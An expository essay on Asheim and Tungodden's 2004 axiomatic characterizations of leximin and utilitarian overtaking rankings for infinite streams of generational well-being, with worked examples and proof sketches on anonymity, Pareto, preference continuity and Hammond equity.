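# Asheim and Tungodden on ranking endless streams of generations by leximin and utilitarian overtaking

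## The problem of ranking futures with infinitely many generations

Intergenerational equity is the part of welfare economics that deals with conflicts of interest between people who live at different times. In the standard cases, a country invests more or cuts its greenhouse gas emissions, giving up some well-being now so that later generations have more of it or run a smaller risk of catastrophe. To judge whether the exchange is worth making, economists describe each possible future by how well off every generation is in it, then look for defensible rules for ranking the futures.

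By the late 1970s, the theory of such rules was well developed for a finite number of generations. Much of it fails when there is no last generation, because totals can be infinite, there may be no worst-off generation, and even "treat all generations equally" is hard to define.

Geir Asheim of the University of Oslo and Bertil Tungodden of the Norwegian School of Economics studied this case in *Resolving distributional conflicts between generations* (2004), a ten-page article in the journal *Economic Theory*. They asked which rankings from the finite case carry over to an endless sequence of generations, and on what assumptions. They found that a shared set of conditions leads to an egalitarian ranking when combined with one extra condition, and to a utilitarian ranking when combined with another. The work had circulated in May 2002 as a discussion paper of the Norwegian School of Economics,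 and it was reprinted in 2007 in Asheim's collection *Justifying, Characterizing and Indicating Sustainability*.

Assuming infinitely many generations is an idealization, which Asheim has supported with some rough arithmetic. In the slides for *Lecture 1 on distributive intergenerational justice* (2016), he estimates that about 7.4 billion people were then alive and around 110 billion had ever lived, or 15 past people for each living one. If the earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, with a steady population of about a billion living to 71, there will be roughly a million future people for each person alive today. A model with no end seems a fair approximation to that, and it doesn't require the modeller to pick a final date.

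### Streams, and two demands on a ranking

A *utility stream* is an infinite list of numbers, $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$, giving the well-being of each generation in order. The first $n$ entries are the stream's *head*, $x^{-n}$, and the rest are its *tail*, $x^{+n}$. This notation and the exact form of the conditions below come from Kamaga and Kojima's *On the extensions of the infinite-horizon leximin and the overtaking criteria* (2008), which restates the 2004 framework before extending it.

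In *Justifying Sustainability* (1999), an earlier paper with Wolfgang Buchholz that appeared in a journal in 2001, Asheim and Tungodden take the number assigned to each generation to be the well-being of a representative member, excluding any altruism or envy towards other generations. The numbers therefore don't reflect inequality within a generation or uncertainty about the future.

A *social welfare relation* is a ranking of streams that is reflexive (every stream is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $y$ as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$). It need not be complete, so some pairs may be unranked, which is not the same as being equally good.

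Two requirements for such a ranking are widely supported. *Strong Pareto* requires that one stream be ranked above another if no generation is worse off in it and at least one is better off. So $(1, 3, 1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ is better than $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, \ldots)$, even though only one generation out of infinitely many gains.

*Finite anonymity* requires that rearranging the well-being of finitely many generations makes a stream neither better nor worse. So $(5, 2, 1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ and $(2, 5, 1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ are equally good. A generation's position in time should not count for or against it. Discounting violates this condition. If each generation counts half as much as the one before, the first two entries contribute 5 + 1 = 6 in the first stream and 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 in the second. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, called discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928,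 and Henry Sidgwick had taken the same view earlier.

Both demands are neutral between egalitarianism and utilitarianism. As Asheim and colleagues point out, they make sense even if we can only say whether one generation's level of well-being is higher or lower than another's. Neither implies that a loss of 3 to one generation cancels a gain of 3 to another. Because the demands are neutral, both of the 2004 results can start from them.

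### Why anonymity has to stop at finitely many generations

The word "finitely" looks like a technicality, and a believer in equal treatment might want to strike it out. The result would be *strong anonymity*, the same demand for every rearrangement, including those that move infinitely many generations. It contradicts strong Pareto. Asheim credits the result to Luc Lauwers (1997) and illustrates it with streams of 0s and 1s:

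$$y = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots)$$
$$x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots)$$

The streams $x$ and $y$ differ only in that generation 1 gets 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, so strong Pareto makes $x$ better. But $x$ is also a rearrangement of $y$. To get $x$ from $y$, we move generation 3's 1 to generation 1, generation 5's to generation 3, generation 7's to generation 5, and so on. We also move generation 1's 0 to generation 2, generation 2's to generation 4, generation 4's to generation 6, and so on. This uses every entry of $y$ exactly once, so strong anonymity makes the two streams equally good. No ranking can therefore satisfy both strong Pareto and strong anonymity.

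With finitely many generations this cannot happen, because a rearrangement preserves the number of 1s. Asheim and Zuber note that in a finite setting leximin, which compares the worst-off first and breaks ties by the next worst-off, is complete and satisfies both strong Pareto and full anonymity.

Strong Pareto is compatible with somewhat more anonymity than the finite kind. Kamaga and Kojima cite a 2007 result by Tapan Mitra and Kaushik Basu that gives the exact boundary. An anonymity condition is compatible with strong Pareto if and only if the rearrangements it covers form a group (combining or undoing them never leads outside the set) and each of them, repeated often enough, brings any given generation back to its starting place. The rearrangement above fails the second requirement, because an entry that starts at generation 7 moves to 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6 and onwards, and never returns.

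Finite anonymity is thus a safe but disputed choice. Luc van Liedekerke and Lauwers objected in 1997 that rearranging only finitely many entries does not amount to impartiality among infinitely many generations. Asheim and Tungodden kept to finite anonymity in 2004, but Asheim has since imposed the strong version in work with co-authors on populations of varying size.

### What the two demands settle by themselves

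Strong Pareto and finite anonymity together generate a ranking called the Suppes–Sen grading principle, which Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen described for finite populations. In the infinite setting, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if some finite rearrangement of $x$ gives every generation at least as much as $y$ does. For example, strong Pareto alone cannot rank $(3, 1, 5, 5, 5, \ldots)$ against $(1, 2, 5, 5, 5, \ldots)$, because generation 1 is better off in the first stream and generation 2 in the second. Swapping the first two entries of the first stream, which finite anonymity permits, gives $(1, 3, 5, 5, 5, \ldots)$, and strong Pareto ranks this above the second stream.

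Anyone who accepts the two demands must also accept every comparison in this ranking. The stream $x$ is exactly as good as its rearrangement (finite anonymity), and the rearrangement is at least as good as $y$ (strong Pareto, or reflexivity if the two are identical), so $x$ is at least as good as $y$ by transitivity. *Ordering Infinite Utility Streams* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2005) reports that Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that every complete ranking that extends the Suppes–Sen one satisfies both demands, and that Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden added the converse, which made the result a characterization.

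Asheim and colleagues also prove that the ranking can be applied with a quick test. Stream $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if there is a cut-off date after which $x$ is nowhere below $y$, and up to which the entries of $x$, sorted from lowest to highest, are nowhere below the sorted entries of $y$. No other reordering needs to be checked, because if the sorted comparison fails, so does every other. For example, if the third-lowest entry up to the cut-off is lower in $x$ than in $y$, then at least three generations in $x$ fall below a level that at most two in $y$ fall below, so reordering these entries cannot make $x$ nowhere lower.

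The test also shows the ranking's limits. Let two generations get 1 and 2 in one stream and 0 and 10 in the other, and let everybody else get 5 in both. The sorted pairs are (1, 2) and (0, 10). The first pair has the higher minimum but the lower maximum, and a longer head adds only the same 5s to both sides, so the streams stay unranked. Being unranked is different from being tied. If the streams were tied, raising (1, 2) to (1, 3) would make the first stream better, but (1, 3) and (0, 10) are unranked too. An egalitarian would prefer the first stream and a utilitarian the second, and two demands that are neutral between these views cannot rank the streams.

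The ranking is still useful. Asheim and colleagues apply it to productive economies, where any generation that is better off than the next could trade places with it and leave a surplus. Any future in which well-being declines at some point is then worse than another feasible one, because the swap makes no difference under finite anonymity and handing out the surplus is an improvement under strong Pareto. This rules out all but the efficient streams that never decline, which was the paper's case for sustainability. Choosing among those streams takes stronger conditions.

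### Preference continuity

A rule for finitely many generations could settle a conflict between two generations when everyone else is unaffected. But some conflicts involve infinitely many generations. Compare $x = (1, 1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ with $y = (0, 2, 2, 2, \ldots)$. The first generation does better in $x$, and every later generation does better in $y$. There is no date after which the streams agree, so a rule for finite lists does not apply.

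Asheim and Tungodden bridge the gap with a condition that ties the comparison of whole streams to comparisons of their heads. The device is a hybrid stream, with the head of $x$ and the tail of $y$:

$$(x^{-n}, y^{+n}) = (x_1, \ldots, x_n, y_{n+1}, y_{n+2}, \ldots)$$

For the pair above, the hybrids are $(1, 2, 2, 2, \ldots)$, $(1, 1, 2, 2, \ldots)$, $(1, 1, 1, 2, \ldots)$, and so on. The $n$th hybrid differs from $y$ in at most the first $n$ entries, so comparing it with $y$ is a finite comparison. As $n$ grows, the hybrid agrees with $x$ over a longer initial stretch. The idea is that $x$ is better than $y$ if replacing the head of $y$ with the head of $x$ is an improvement at every cut-off from some point on. This idea has two versions.

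Under *weak preference continuity*, $x$ is strictly better than $y$ if there is a date $N$ such that $(x^{-n}, y^{+n})$ is strictly better than $y$ for every $n \geq N$.

*Strong preference continuity* requires that if there is a date $N$ such that $(x^{-n}, y^{+n})$ is at least as good as $y$ for every $n \geq N$, and strictly better for infinitely many $n$, then $x$ is strictly better than $y$.

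The versions differ in how they treat ties. The weak version applies only when the hybrid ranks strictly higher at every late date. The strong version also allows ties at some late dates, even infinitely many, as long as the hybrid never ranks lower at a late date and ranks strictly higher at infinitely many of them. Because the strong version reaches the same conclusion from a premise that is easier to satisfy, it implies the weak version and places a stricter condition on rankings.

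Alternating streams show the difference between strong and weak preference continuity. Let $x = (1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots)$ and $y = (0, 1, 0, 1, \ldots)$, and consider the hybrid that follows $x$ up to a cut-off and $y$ afterwards. At an even cut-off, the heads of $x$ and $y$ contain the same number of 1s, so by finite anonymity the hybrid is exactly as good as $y$. At an odd cut-off, the head of $x$ has one more 1, so the hybrid is better than $y$. Strong preference continuity then ranks $x$ above $y$, while the weak version does not apply. The strong version's ranking is not obviously desirable, since $x$ and $y$ differ only in which generation of each successive pair gets the 1.

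In their abstract, Asheim and Tungodden summarize the idea as preference at "infinitely many truncating times", but their exact conditions also require that the preferred stream never be worse after some date. For example, let $x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, \ldots)$ and $y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, \ldots)$. If we compare the streams only up to a given date, strong Pareto and finite anonymity alone rank $x$ higher at every odd date and $y$ higher at every even date. A rule that required only preference at infinitely many dates would therefore rank each stream above the other.

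The summary also mentions indifference, which neither condition covers but which follows from strong Pareto. Suppose the hybrid is exactly as good as $y$ at every date from $N$ on. Any two successive hybrids from $N$ on are then equally good, and they differ at one generation at most, so by strong Pareto $x$ and $y$ must agree at that generation. The streams therefore agree everywhere after $N$, which means that $x$ is the hybrid at $N$ and is as good as $y$.

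Preference continuity assumes more than it may appear to. In the example with $x = (1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ and $y = (0, 2, 2, \ldots)$, each hybrid is worse than the one before. By strong Pareto, $(1, 2, 2, 2, \ldots)$ is better than $(1, 1, 2, 2, \ldots)$, which is better than $(1, 1, 1, 2, \ldots)$, and $x$ is worse than all of them. Every hybrid still has infinitely many generations at 2, while $x$ has none. Someone who thinks each hybrid is better than $y$, because nobody in it is at 0, could therefore still hesitate about $x$, but preference continuity rules this out. It requires strict preference to carry over to the limit, whereas ordinary continuity conditions require this only of "at least as good".

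The ordinary continuity conditions cannot be used here, because Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking that is continuous in the usual sense satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Both versions of preference continuity are compatible with those two axioms. Others have used similar conditions, which suggests that the choice of hybrids has no peculiar effect. William Brock used a similar axiom in 1970, and Basu and Mitra (2007) compare the two heads followed by zeros forever instead of by a common tail. Kamaga and Kojima observe that the 2004 conditions and Basu and Mitra's are equivalent for any ranking that contains the basic leximin or utilitarian ranking, which compares heads by a finite rule and tails by strong Pareto.

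### What it means to characterize a ranking here

These conditions leave the ranking of some pairs of streams open, so they do not single out one ranking. Under the 2004 theorems, a ranking satisfies the conditions if and only if a certain incomplete ranking is a *subrelation* of it.

One ranking is a subrelation of a second if the second ranks $x$ strictly above $y$ whenever the first does, and ranks them as equally good whenever the first does. For example, the Suppes–Sen ranking is not a subrelation of a ranking that makes all streams equally good, because that ranking turns every strict comparison in the Suppes–Sen ranking into a tie, even though it reverses none of them.

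Kamaga and Kojima call the ranking named in a theorem of this kind the "least restrictive" one that meets the conditions. It contains exactly the verdicts that all qualifying rankings share. Anyone who accepts the conditions must accept those verdicts, but may rank the remaining pairs either way as long as the result stays transitive and still meets the conditions. The Suppes–Sen ranking is the least restrictive one that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) calls such minimal rankings "core" relations.

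Complete rankings that satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity exist, because every reflexive and transitive ranking can be extended to a complete one, by a lemma of Edward Szpilrajn's in a version due to Kenneth Arrow. But William Zame (2007) and Lauwers (2010) showed that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking. Asheim (2010), in *Intergenerational Equity*, concludes that a ranking one can write down must either be incomplete or give up something on equal treatment or on sensitivity to each generation's interests. Asheim and Tungodden accept incompleteness, and their theorems identify the part of the ranking that the conditions determine.

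Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and preference continuity are the shared conditions. They include no rule for trading one generation's interests against another's, which is needed to compare (1, 2) with (0, 10). Asheim and Tungodden therefore add either Hammond equity or two-generation unit comparability. Under Hammond equity, narrowing the gap between two generations in conflict without reversing their order never makes a stream worse. Two-generation unit comparability means that the ranking of two streams doesn't change when the same amounts are added to both, at two generations only.

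## The egalitarian route: from Hammond equity to leximin

Peter Hammond proposed the egalitarian condition in 1976, in a paper that connected Arrow's theory of social choice with John Rawls's difference principle. Under that principle, inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Economists often model it as *maximin*, which ranks options by the worst-off position alone. Maximin ranks (1, 2) and (1, 10) as equal, so it violates strong Pareto. As Asheim and Zuber recount, Sen suggested *leximin* in 1970, which breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on up the ranks.

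### Siding with the worse-off of two

Hammond equity looks much weaker than leximin because it covers only conflicts between two generations. One such conflict is the case that strong Pareto and finite anonymity left open, in which generations 1 and 2 get either (1, 2) or (0, 10) and no one else is affected. Hammond equity ranks the stream with (1, 2) as at least as good. Generation 2 gets 8 less in that stream, but generation 1 is worse off than generation 2 in both streams and would get even less under (0, 10).

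For infinite streams, the condition applies to any two generations $i$ and $j$. Writing $x \succsim y$ for "$x$ is at least as good as $y$", it requires that

$$\text{if } y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j \text{ and } x_k = y_k \text{ for every other } k, \text{ then } x \succsim y.$$

Hammond equity does not limit how large generation $j$'s loss may be relative to generation $i$'s gain; it could be a thousand times as large. One defence of this is that we can often tell which of two people is worse off, but not how one person's gain compares in size with another's loss.

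If only levels of well-being are comparable, few options remain, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) proved for finite populations in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. The ranking must not change when we stretch the scale of well-being in the same way for everybody. For example, a stretch that keeps 0 and 10 in place but moves 1 to 9 and 2 to 9.5 turns the choice between (1, 2) and (0, 10) into a choice between (9, 9.5) and (0, 10), so the ranking must resolve both in the same way. Some stretch connects any two conflicts of this shape, so the ranking must resolve them all in the same way. They cannot all be ties, because (1, 2) and (1.5, 2) would then both tie with (0, 10), and therefore with each other, which violates strong Pareto. The worse-off person must therefore win all of these conflicts or lose all of them.

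The proof also assumes anonymity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that people who are equally well off in every option don't affect the ranking. Anyone who accepts all the proof's assumptions, and doesn't want the ranking always to favor the better-off person, must accept Hammond equity.

In *Hammond Equity*, Tungodden (1999) derived leximin from a much weaker two-person condition. He concluded that Hammond's result does not depend on comparing only levels or on ignoring unaffected people. This gives a reason to doubt that leximin follows only because the preceding argument bans comparisons of gains and losses.

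### From two generations to any finite number

Hammond equity alone implies only that the more equal stream is "at least as good", but adding strong Pareto makes the preference strict. For example, (0.5, 1.5) is at least as good as (0, 10) by Hammond equity, and (1, 2) is better than (0.5, 1.5) by strong Pareto because both generations gain, so (1, 2) is strictly better than (0, 10). Bossert and colleagues use the same argument to show that (2, 2) is strictly better than (0, 10), although Hammond equity itself doesn't cover cases where the two generations end up equal.

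Now let two generations lose instead of one. Compare (0, 10, 10) with (1, 2, 2), with the same tail after each. Hammond equity does not apply directly, because three generations are affected, but we can take the losers one at a time:

$$(0, 10, 10) \;\to\; (0.4, 1.9, 10) \;\to\; (0.8, 1.9, 1.9) \;\to\; (1, 2, 2).$$

The first step narrows the gap between generations 1 and 2, and the second narrows the gap between generations 1 and 3. By Hammond equity, neither step makes the stream worse. The last step raises all three generations, so it is an improvement by strong Pareto. By transitivity, (1, 2, 2) is better than (0, 10, 10). With 99 losers, generation 1 could rise by 0.01 at each of 99 steps, reaching 0.99, while the others come down to 1.9 one at a time. The last step is again an improvement by strong Pareto.

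The same method settles every leximin comparison between heads of equal length. Finite anonymity lets us sort both heads from lowest to highest. Suppose that they agree below rank $m$ and that $x$ has the higher entry at rank $m$, though $y$ may be higher at every rank above $m$. We raise $y$'s entry at rank $m$ by small amounts, keeping it below $x$'s entry there. With each rise, we lower one of $y$'s higher entries to just below the corresponding entry of $x$. The lowered entry can stay above $y$'s entry at rank $m$ because $x$'s entries above rank $m$ are at least as high as $x$'s entry at rank $m$. At the end, the modified $y$ is nowhere above $x$ and is lower at rank $m$, so strong Pareto completes the proof.

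Hammond proved this for finite populations in 1976, and d'Aspremont and Gevers restated it in terms of utility levels, with a slightly stronger equity condition. The argument also works for incomplete rankings. In *Formal welfarism and intergenerational equity*, d'Aspremont (2007) proved by induction that any ranking that agrees with leximin in every two-person conflict must agree with it for any finite number of people. Hammond (1979) had found a more general pattern in *Equity in Two Person Situations*. If individual welfare functions are unrestricted and irrelevant alternatives have no influence, a society that settles all two-person conflicts by leximin, or by Suppes's criterion of justice, must settle every conflict the same way.

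Hammond equity is therefore stronger than it looks. Anyone who accepts it as a reasonable way to settle a conflict between two people, along with strong Pareto and finite anonymity, is also committed to leximin for a million people.

### The leximin theorem

*Leximin overtaking* extends the finite rule to whole streams. It ranks $x$ above $y$ if there is a date $N$ such that the head of $x$ is leximin-better than the head of $y$ at every cut-off $n \geq N$. It ranks the streams as equally good if their heads tie at every cut-off from some date on. It leaves all other pairs unranked.

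In Kamaga and Kojima's restatement of the 2004 theorem, a social welfare relation satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity, Hammond equity and weak preference continuity if and only if leximin overtaking is a subrelation of it.

To prove the first direction, we assume that a ranking meets the four conditions and that leximin overtaking places $x$ above $y$. Then there is a date $N$ such that the head $x^{-n}$ is leximin-better than the head $y^{-n}$ for every $n \geq N$. Attaching the tail of $y$ to both heads gives the hybrid $(x^{-n}, y^{+n})$ and $y$ itself. These streams differ only in their heads, so by the finite result the ranking places the hybrid above $y$ for every $n \geq N$. By weak preference continuity, the ranking also places $x$ above $y$.

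The case of ties can be proved without continuity. Two lists tie under leximin only if they contain the same numbers in some order. So if the heads of $x$ and $y$ tie at every date from $N$ on, the entries added at each date after $N$ must be equal. The streams therefore have the same tail after $N$, which makes $x$ a finite rearrangement of $y$, and finite anonymity implies that the two are equally good.

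For the other direction, take any ranking that keeps all the verdicts of leximin overtaking, and check the conditions:

- **Strong Pareto.** If $x$ is nowhere below $y$ and is higher for generation 5, say, its head is leximin-better at every cut-off from 5 on.
- **Finite anonymity.** After the last generation that a finite rearrangement moves, the two heads contain the same numbers and therefore tie.
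- **Hammond equity.** Once the head includes both generations in the conflict, the stream with the narrower gap is leximin-better.
- **Weak preference continuity.** Suppose the hybrid $(x^{-n}, y^{+n})$ is better than $y$ at every $n \geq N$. Leximin is complete on finite lists, and adding the same number to two lists never changes how they compare. Leximin overtaking therefore ranks each hybrid against $y$ exactly as leximin ranks the two heads. If the head of $x$ were worse or tied at some $n \geq N$, the hybrid would be worse than $y$ or tied with it, contrary to the assumption. So the head of $x$ is leximin-better at every $n \geq N$, and $x$ is better than $y$.

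Strong preference continuity leads to *leximin catching-up*, under which $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, from some date on, the head of $x$ is at least as good as the head of $y$ at every cut-off. A ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity, Hammond equity and strong preference continuity if and only if leximin catching-up is a subrelation of it. The proof is the same, except that the heads may now tie at some late dates.

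Both rankings are incomplete. *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams* (2012), by Asheim and Zuber, obtains a complete ranking by giving up sensitivity to some generations.

### What continuity adds

Bossert and colleagues characterized leximin without a continuity condition. In their ranking, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if there is a cut-off generation such that $x$ is at least as good as $y by leximin up to that generation, and every later generation is at least as well off in $x$ as in $y$. They proved that a complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Hammond equity if and only if it extends their ranking.

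The difference appears when a conflict involves infinitely many generations. Compare $x = (1, 2, 2, \ldots)$ with $y = (0, 10, 10, \ldots)$. The ranking of Bossert and colleagues does not rank this pair. At every cut-off, the tail of $x$ is lower than the tail of $y$, so $x$ is not at least as good as $y$. The head of $y$ always contains a 0, while the lowest entry in the head of $x$ is 1, so $y$ is not at least as good as $x$ either. Leximin overtaking ranks $x$ above $y$ because the head of $x$ has the higher minimum at every cut-off.

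| Pair of streams | Bossert and colleagues | Leximin overtaking | Leximin catching-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 5, 5, …) and (0, 10, 5, 5, …) | (1, 2, 5, 5, …) better | (1, 2, 5, 5, …) better | (1, 2, 5, 5, …) better |
| (1, 2, 2, 2, …) and (0, 10, 10, 10, …) | unranked | (1, 2, 2, 2, …) better | (1, 2, 2, 2, …) better |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) | unranked | unranked | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) better |

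The verdict in the middle row depends on which finite groups of generations we compare. The 2004 conditions use the first $n$ generations, and d'Aspremont objects that this privileges the present and the near future. His alternative starts from leximin for two people and adds a strict verdict only when the comparison gives that verdict for *every* finite group above some size. The comparison favors $(0, 10, 10, \ldots)$ for groups that leave out generation 1, so his alternative doesn't rank the pair. His ranking is equivalent to that of Bossert and colleagues.

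In this example, though, comparing initial segments lets a single badly-off generation decide the ranking wherever it stands, because every generation eventually enters the head and stays in it. If the generation with 1 or 0 were the fiftieth instead of the first, leximin would rank the stream with the 10s higher on heads up to cut-off 49 and the stream with the 2s higher from cut-off 50 on, so leximin overtaking would give the same verdict.

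### One small gain against infinitely many losses

We can read the middle row as a decision about saving. Generation 1 could give up its one unit of well-being to make an investment that raises every later generation from 2 to 10. Leximin overtaking rules the investment out, and would do so even if generation 1 had only 0.01 to lose and each later generation had only 0.02 without the investment. Many people will think no plausible concern for the worst-off can justify this.

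The problem also arises with finitely many generations. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe leximin as making a dictator of the lowest rank at which two options differ, and remark that its "extremism" is clear when the worst-off person opposes everybody else. With a million generations, leximin ranks a small gain for the worst-off one above losses for the other 999,999.

An egalitarian can reply that nobody suffers the total loss. Each later generation loses 8 and is left with 2, which is more than generation 1 has under either policy. Hammond equity favours generation 1 over any one of them, and the egalitarian can add that a billion of their weaker claims don't amount to one stronger claim. The objector will answer that numbers do matter. But the stepwise derivation is harder for the objector to answer, because it doesn't assume that numbers are irrelevant. It uses only judgements about two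 generations at a time, plus strong Pareto and transitivity. Anyone who thinks that a large enough finite number of losers should prevail has to reject at least one of those judgements.

Someone can reject Hammond equity and still care about inequality. The transfer principle of Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton favours moving a fixed amount from a better-off to a worse-off generation, as in going from (0, 10) to (4, 6), but it doesn't apply when the better-off generation loses more than the worse-off one gains. Bossert and colleagues show that strong Pareto and Hammond equity together imply this principle. They also characterize the complete rankings that satisfy it along with strong Pareto and finite anonymity, a wider class than the leximin rankings. The transfer principle seems the better choice for someone concerned about the size of the losses.

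There is also a way to accept Hammond equity and resist only the infinite case. Since the ranking of Bossert and colleagues leaves $(1, 2, 2, \ldots)$ and $(0, 10, 10, \ldots)$ open, some complete extension of it places $(0, 10, 10, \ldots)$ higher and still satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity. On such a view, generation 1 prevails over any finite number of losers:

$$(1, \underbrace{2, \ldots, 2}_{n \text{ losers}}, 10, 10, \ldots) \;\text{ is better than }\; (0, 10, 10, \ldots) \quad \text{for every } n,$$

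and yet $(1, 2, 2, \ldots)$, where the losses never stop, is worse. Preference continuity excludes exactly this combination. It is what carries the priority of the worst-off from finitely many losers to infinitely many.

Judging the limit differently isn't absurd, as with the earlier hybrids, but it fits poorly with the usual reason for accepting Hammond equity. If generation 1 has priority because it is worse off than each loser, how many other generations escape the loss seems irrelevant.

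### A condition that egalitarians and utilitarians can share

Asheim and Tungodden later proposed an equity condition that avoids this objection. They introduced *Hammond Equity for the Future* in *Do Koopmans’ postulates lead to discounted utilitarianism?* (2004) and examined it further in *A new equity condition for infinite utility streams* (2005). It concerns a sacrifice by the present generation that gives every future generation the same gain. If the present remains better off than the future even after the sacrifice, the sacrifice does not make the stream worse:

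$$\text{if } y_1 > x_1 > d > c, \text{ then } (x_1, d, d, \ldots) \succsim (y_1, c, c, \ldots).$$

For example, $(5, 2, 2, \ldots)$ must be at least as good as $(10, 1, 1, \ldots)$. Leximin overtaking ranks them this way because, in every head of two or more generations, the lowest entry is 2 for the first stream and 1 for the second. *Utilitarian overtaking*, which compares running totals, gives the same ranking. Both totals are 15 after six generations, and the first stream is ahead from the seventh on, starting at 17 against 16. If the first generation sacrificed more or each later generation gained less, the first stream would still move ahead, but later.

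Given strong Pareto, finite anonymity and weak preference continuity, Hammond equity implies the new condition, which is therefore weaker. Utilitarians reject Hammond equity. The new condition covers conflicts in which the worse-off are also more numerous. In the saving example, the interests of the single worst-off generation conflicted with those of all the others, and egalitarians and utilitarians disagree about such cases.

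Discounting violates the condition. If each generation counts half as much as the one before, $(10, 1, 1, \ldots)$ has a value of 11 and $(5, 2, 2, \ldots)$ only 7. Milder discounting violates it too. If each generation counts 99 percent as much as the one before, all future generations together have a weight of 99, so a gain of 0.01 for each of them adds 0.99 and cannot make up for a sacrifice of 5 today.

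In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed an influential set of postulates for discounting. Working with variations on them, Asheim and Tungodden characterized discounted utilitarianism by combining a utilitarian condition with the failure of Hammond Equity for the Future. In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden instead imposed the equity condition within Koopmans's general framework. They obtained a class of numerical welfare functions that satisfy it, but had to give up one of his postulates, which they consider ethically questionable.

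## The utilitarian route: from comparable gains to overtaking

Hammond equity resolves a conflict between two generations according to which is worse off. A utilitarian instead compares how much each would gain or lose, and gives equal gains the same weight whoever receives them.

Part of the case for this is the familiar objection to discounting by date of birth. Asheim and Buchholz (2000) set out the objection in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, assuming a constant population and no uncertainty. Nakamura notes in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2026) that even at a discount rate of 1 percent per period, well-being 100 periods from now counts for only about 37 percent of its actual value.

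An egalitarian can accept all of this, because it supports only finite anonymity. The utilitarian also needs the claim that equal gains matter equally even when one recipient is much better off than the other. John Harsanyi argued for this claim in 1953 by imagining someone who must choose without knowing which person they will be. If all $n$ positions are equally likely, expected well-being is the total divided by $n$, so a chooser who maximizes it picks the larger total. But such a chooser might care more about avoiding the worst position. The argument also works only for finite $n$, since no lottery gives infinitely many generations an equal chance. At best it supports adding up well-being over a head, and it leaves open how to compare whole streams.

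### From Ramsey's sum to running totals

In 1928, Ramsey asked how much a nation should save and proposed maximizing the undiscounted sum of well-being over all time. That sum is usually infinite, so Ramsey instead added up shortfalls from a highest attainable level, which he called Bliss. This works only if such a level exists and the shortfalls have a finite total. d'Aspremont cites a 1962 paper by Sukhamoy Chakravarty on the limitations of Ramsey's criterion.

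In 1965, Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker avoided infinite sums by comparing the totals of two streams up to each date and checking whether one stays ahead. Brock's 1970 axioms, including the one that resembles preference continuity, provided a foundation for this overtaking criterion. Asheim and Tungodden derived the criterion by combining such a condition with one already familiar from the theory for finite populations.

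### What unit comparability assumes

That condition is two-generation unit comparability. In Kamaga and Kojima's restatement, it requires that for any two generations $i$ and $j$, and any list of amounts $a$ that is zero for everyone else,

$$\text{if } x \succsim y, \text{ then } x + a \succsim y + a.$$

The amounts may be negative, so we can undo any addition. Strict preferences therefore stay strict, and ties stay ties.

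Under this condition, differences in well-being are comparable between generations, but levels are not. Adding 20 to generation 1 in both streams must not change their ranking, even if it turns generation 1 from the worse-off generation into the better-off one. The condition is incompatible with Hammond equity. We saw that Hammond equity and strong Pareto place (1, 2) above (0, 10), where the pairs give the well-being of generations 1 and 2 and all other generations are unaffected. Adding 20 to generation 1 gives (21, 2) and (20, 10). By unit comparability, (21, 2) must still be better. But generation 2 is now the worse-off one, so Hammond equity makes (20, 10) at least as good.

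Nakamura describes two ways to understand conditions of this kind. The first is that if we lack the information to fix a common zero for the well-being of different generations, moving one generation's zero should not affect the ranking. The second applies even if levels are fully comparable. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and the addition $a$ is as good as itself, then combining $x$ with $a$ should be at least as good as combining $y$ with $a$. An egalitarian will reject the second argument because the value of a further gain may depend on how well off its recipient already is. The first is harder to reject, but it fails if we can tell who is worse off.

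### From mirror images to totals

Unit comparability does not mention sums. They come from combining it with finite anonymity. By finite anonymity, (7.5, 2.5) is as good as (2.5, 7.5). Adding 2.5 to generation 1 and taking 2.5 from generation 2 in both streams gives

$$(10, 0) \sim (5, 5),$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as".

The same trick works for any two pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ and $(v_1, v_2)$ with $u_1 + u_2 = v_1 + v_2$. Nakamura's proof changes only generation 2's well-being, adding $v_1 - u_2$ to it in both pairs. The pairs become $(u_1, v_1)$ and $(v_1, u_1)$, which tie because they are mirror images. Removing the added amount from both preserves the tie. For (10, 0) and (5, 5), the added amount is 5, and the new pairs are (10, 5) and (5, 10).

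For longer heads, we can move well-being between neighbours until one head matches the other:

$$(6, 1, 2) \;\to\; (3, 4, 2) \;\to\; (3, 3, 3).$$

Each step changes the levels of two generations and keeps their sum, so the ranking treats all three heads as equally good when the same tail follows each. A head with $n$ generations needs at most $n - 1$ steps, because each step gives one generation its target level and passes the difference to the next. The last generation also reaches its target because the totals are equal. If the first head had been (6, 1, 3), the same steps would have led to (3, 3, 4), which is better than (3, 3, 3) by strong Pareto.

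Any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and unit comparability must rank two streams that are identical from some generation on by their total utility before that point. As with leximin, judgements about two generations at a time are enough to resolve every conflict among finitely many generations.

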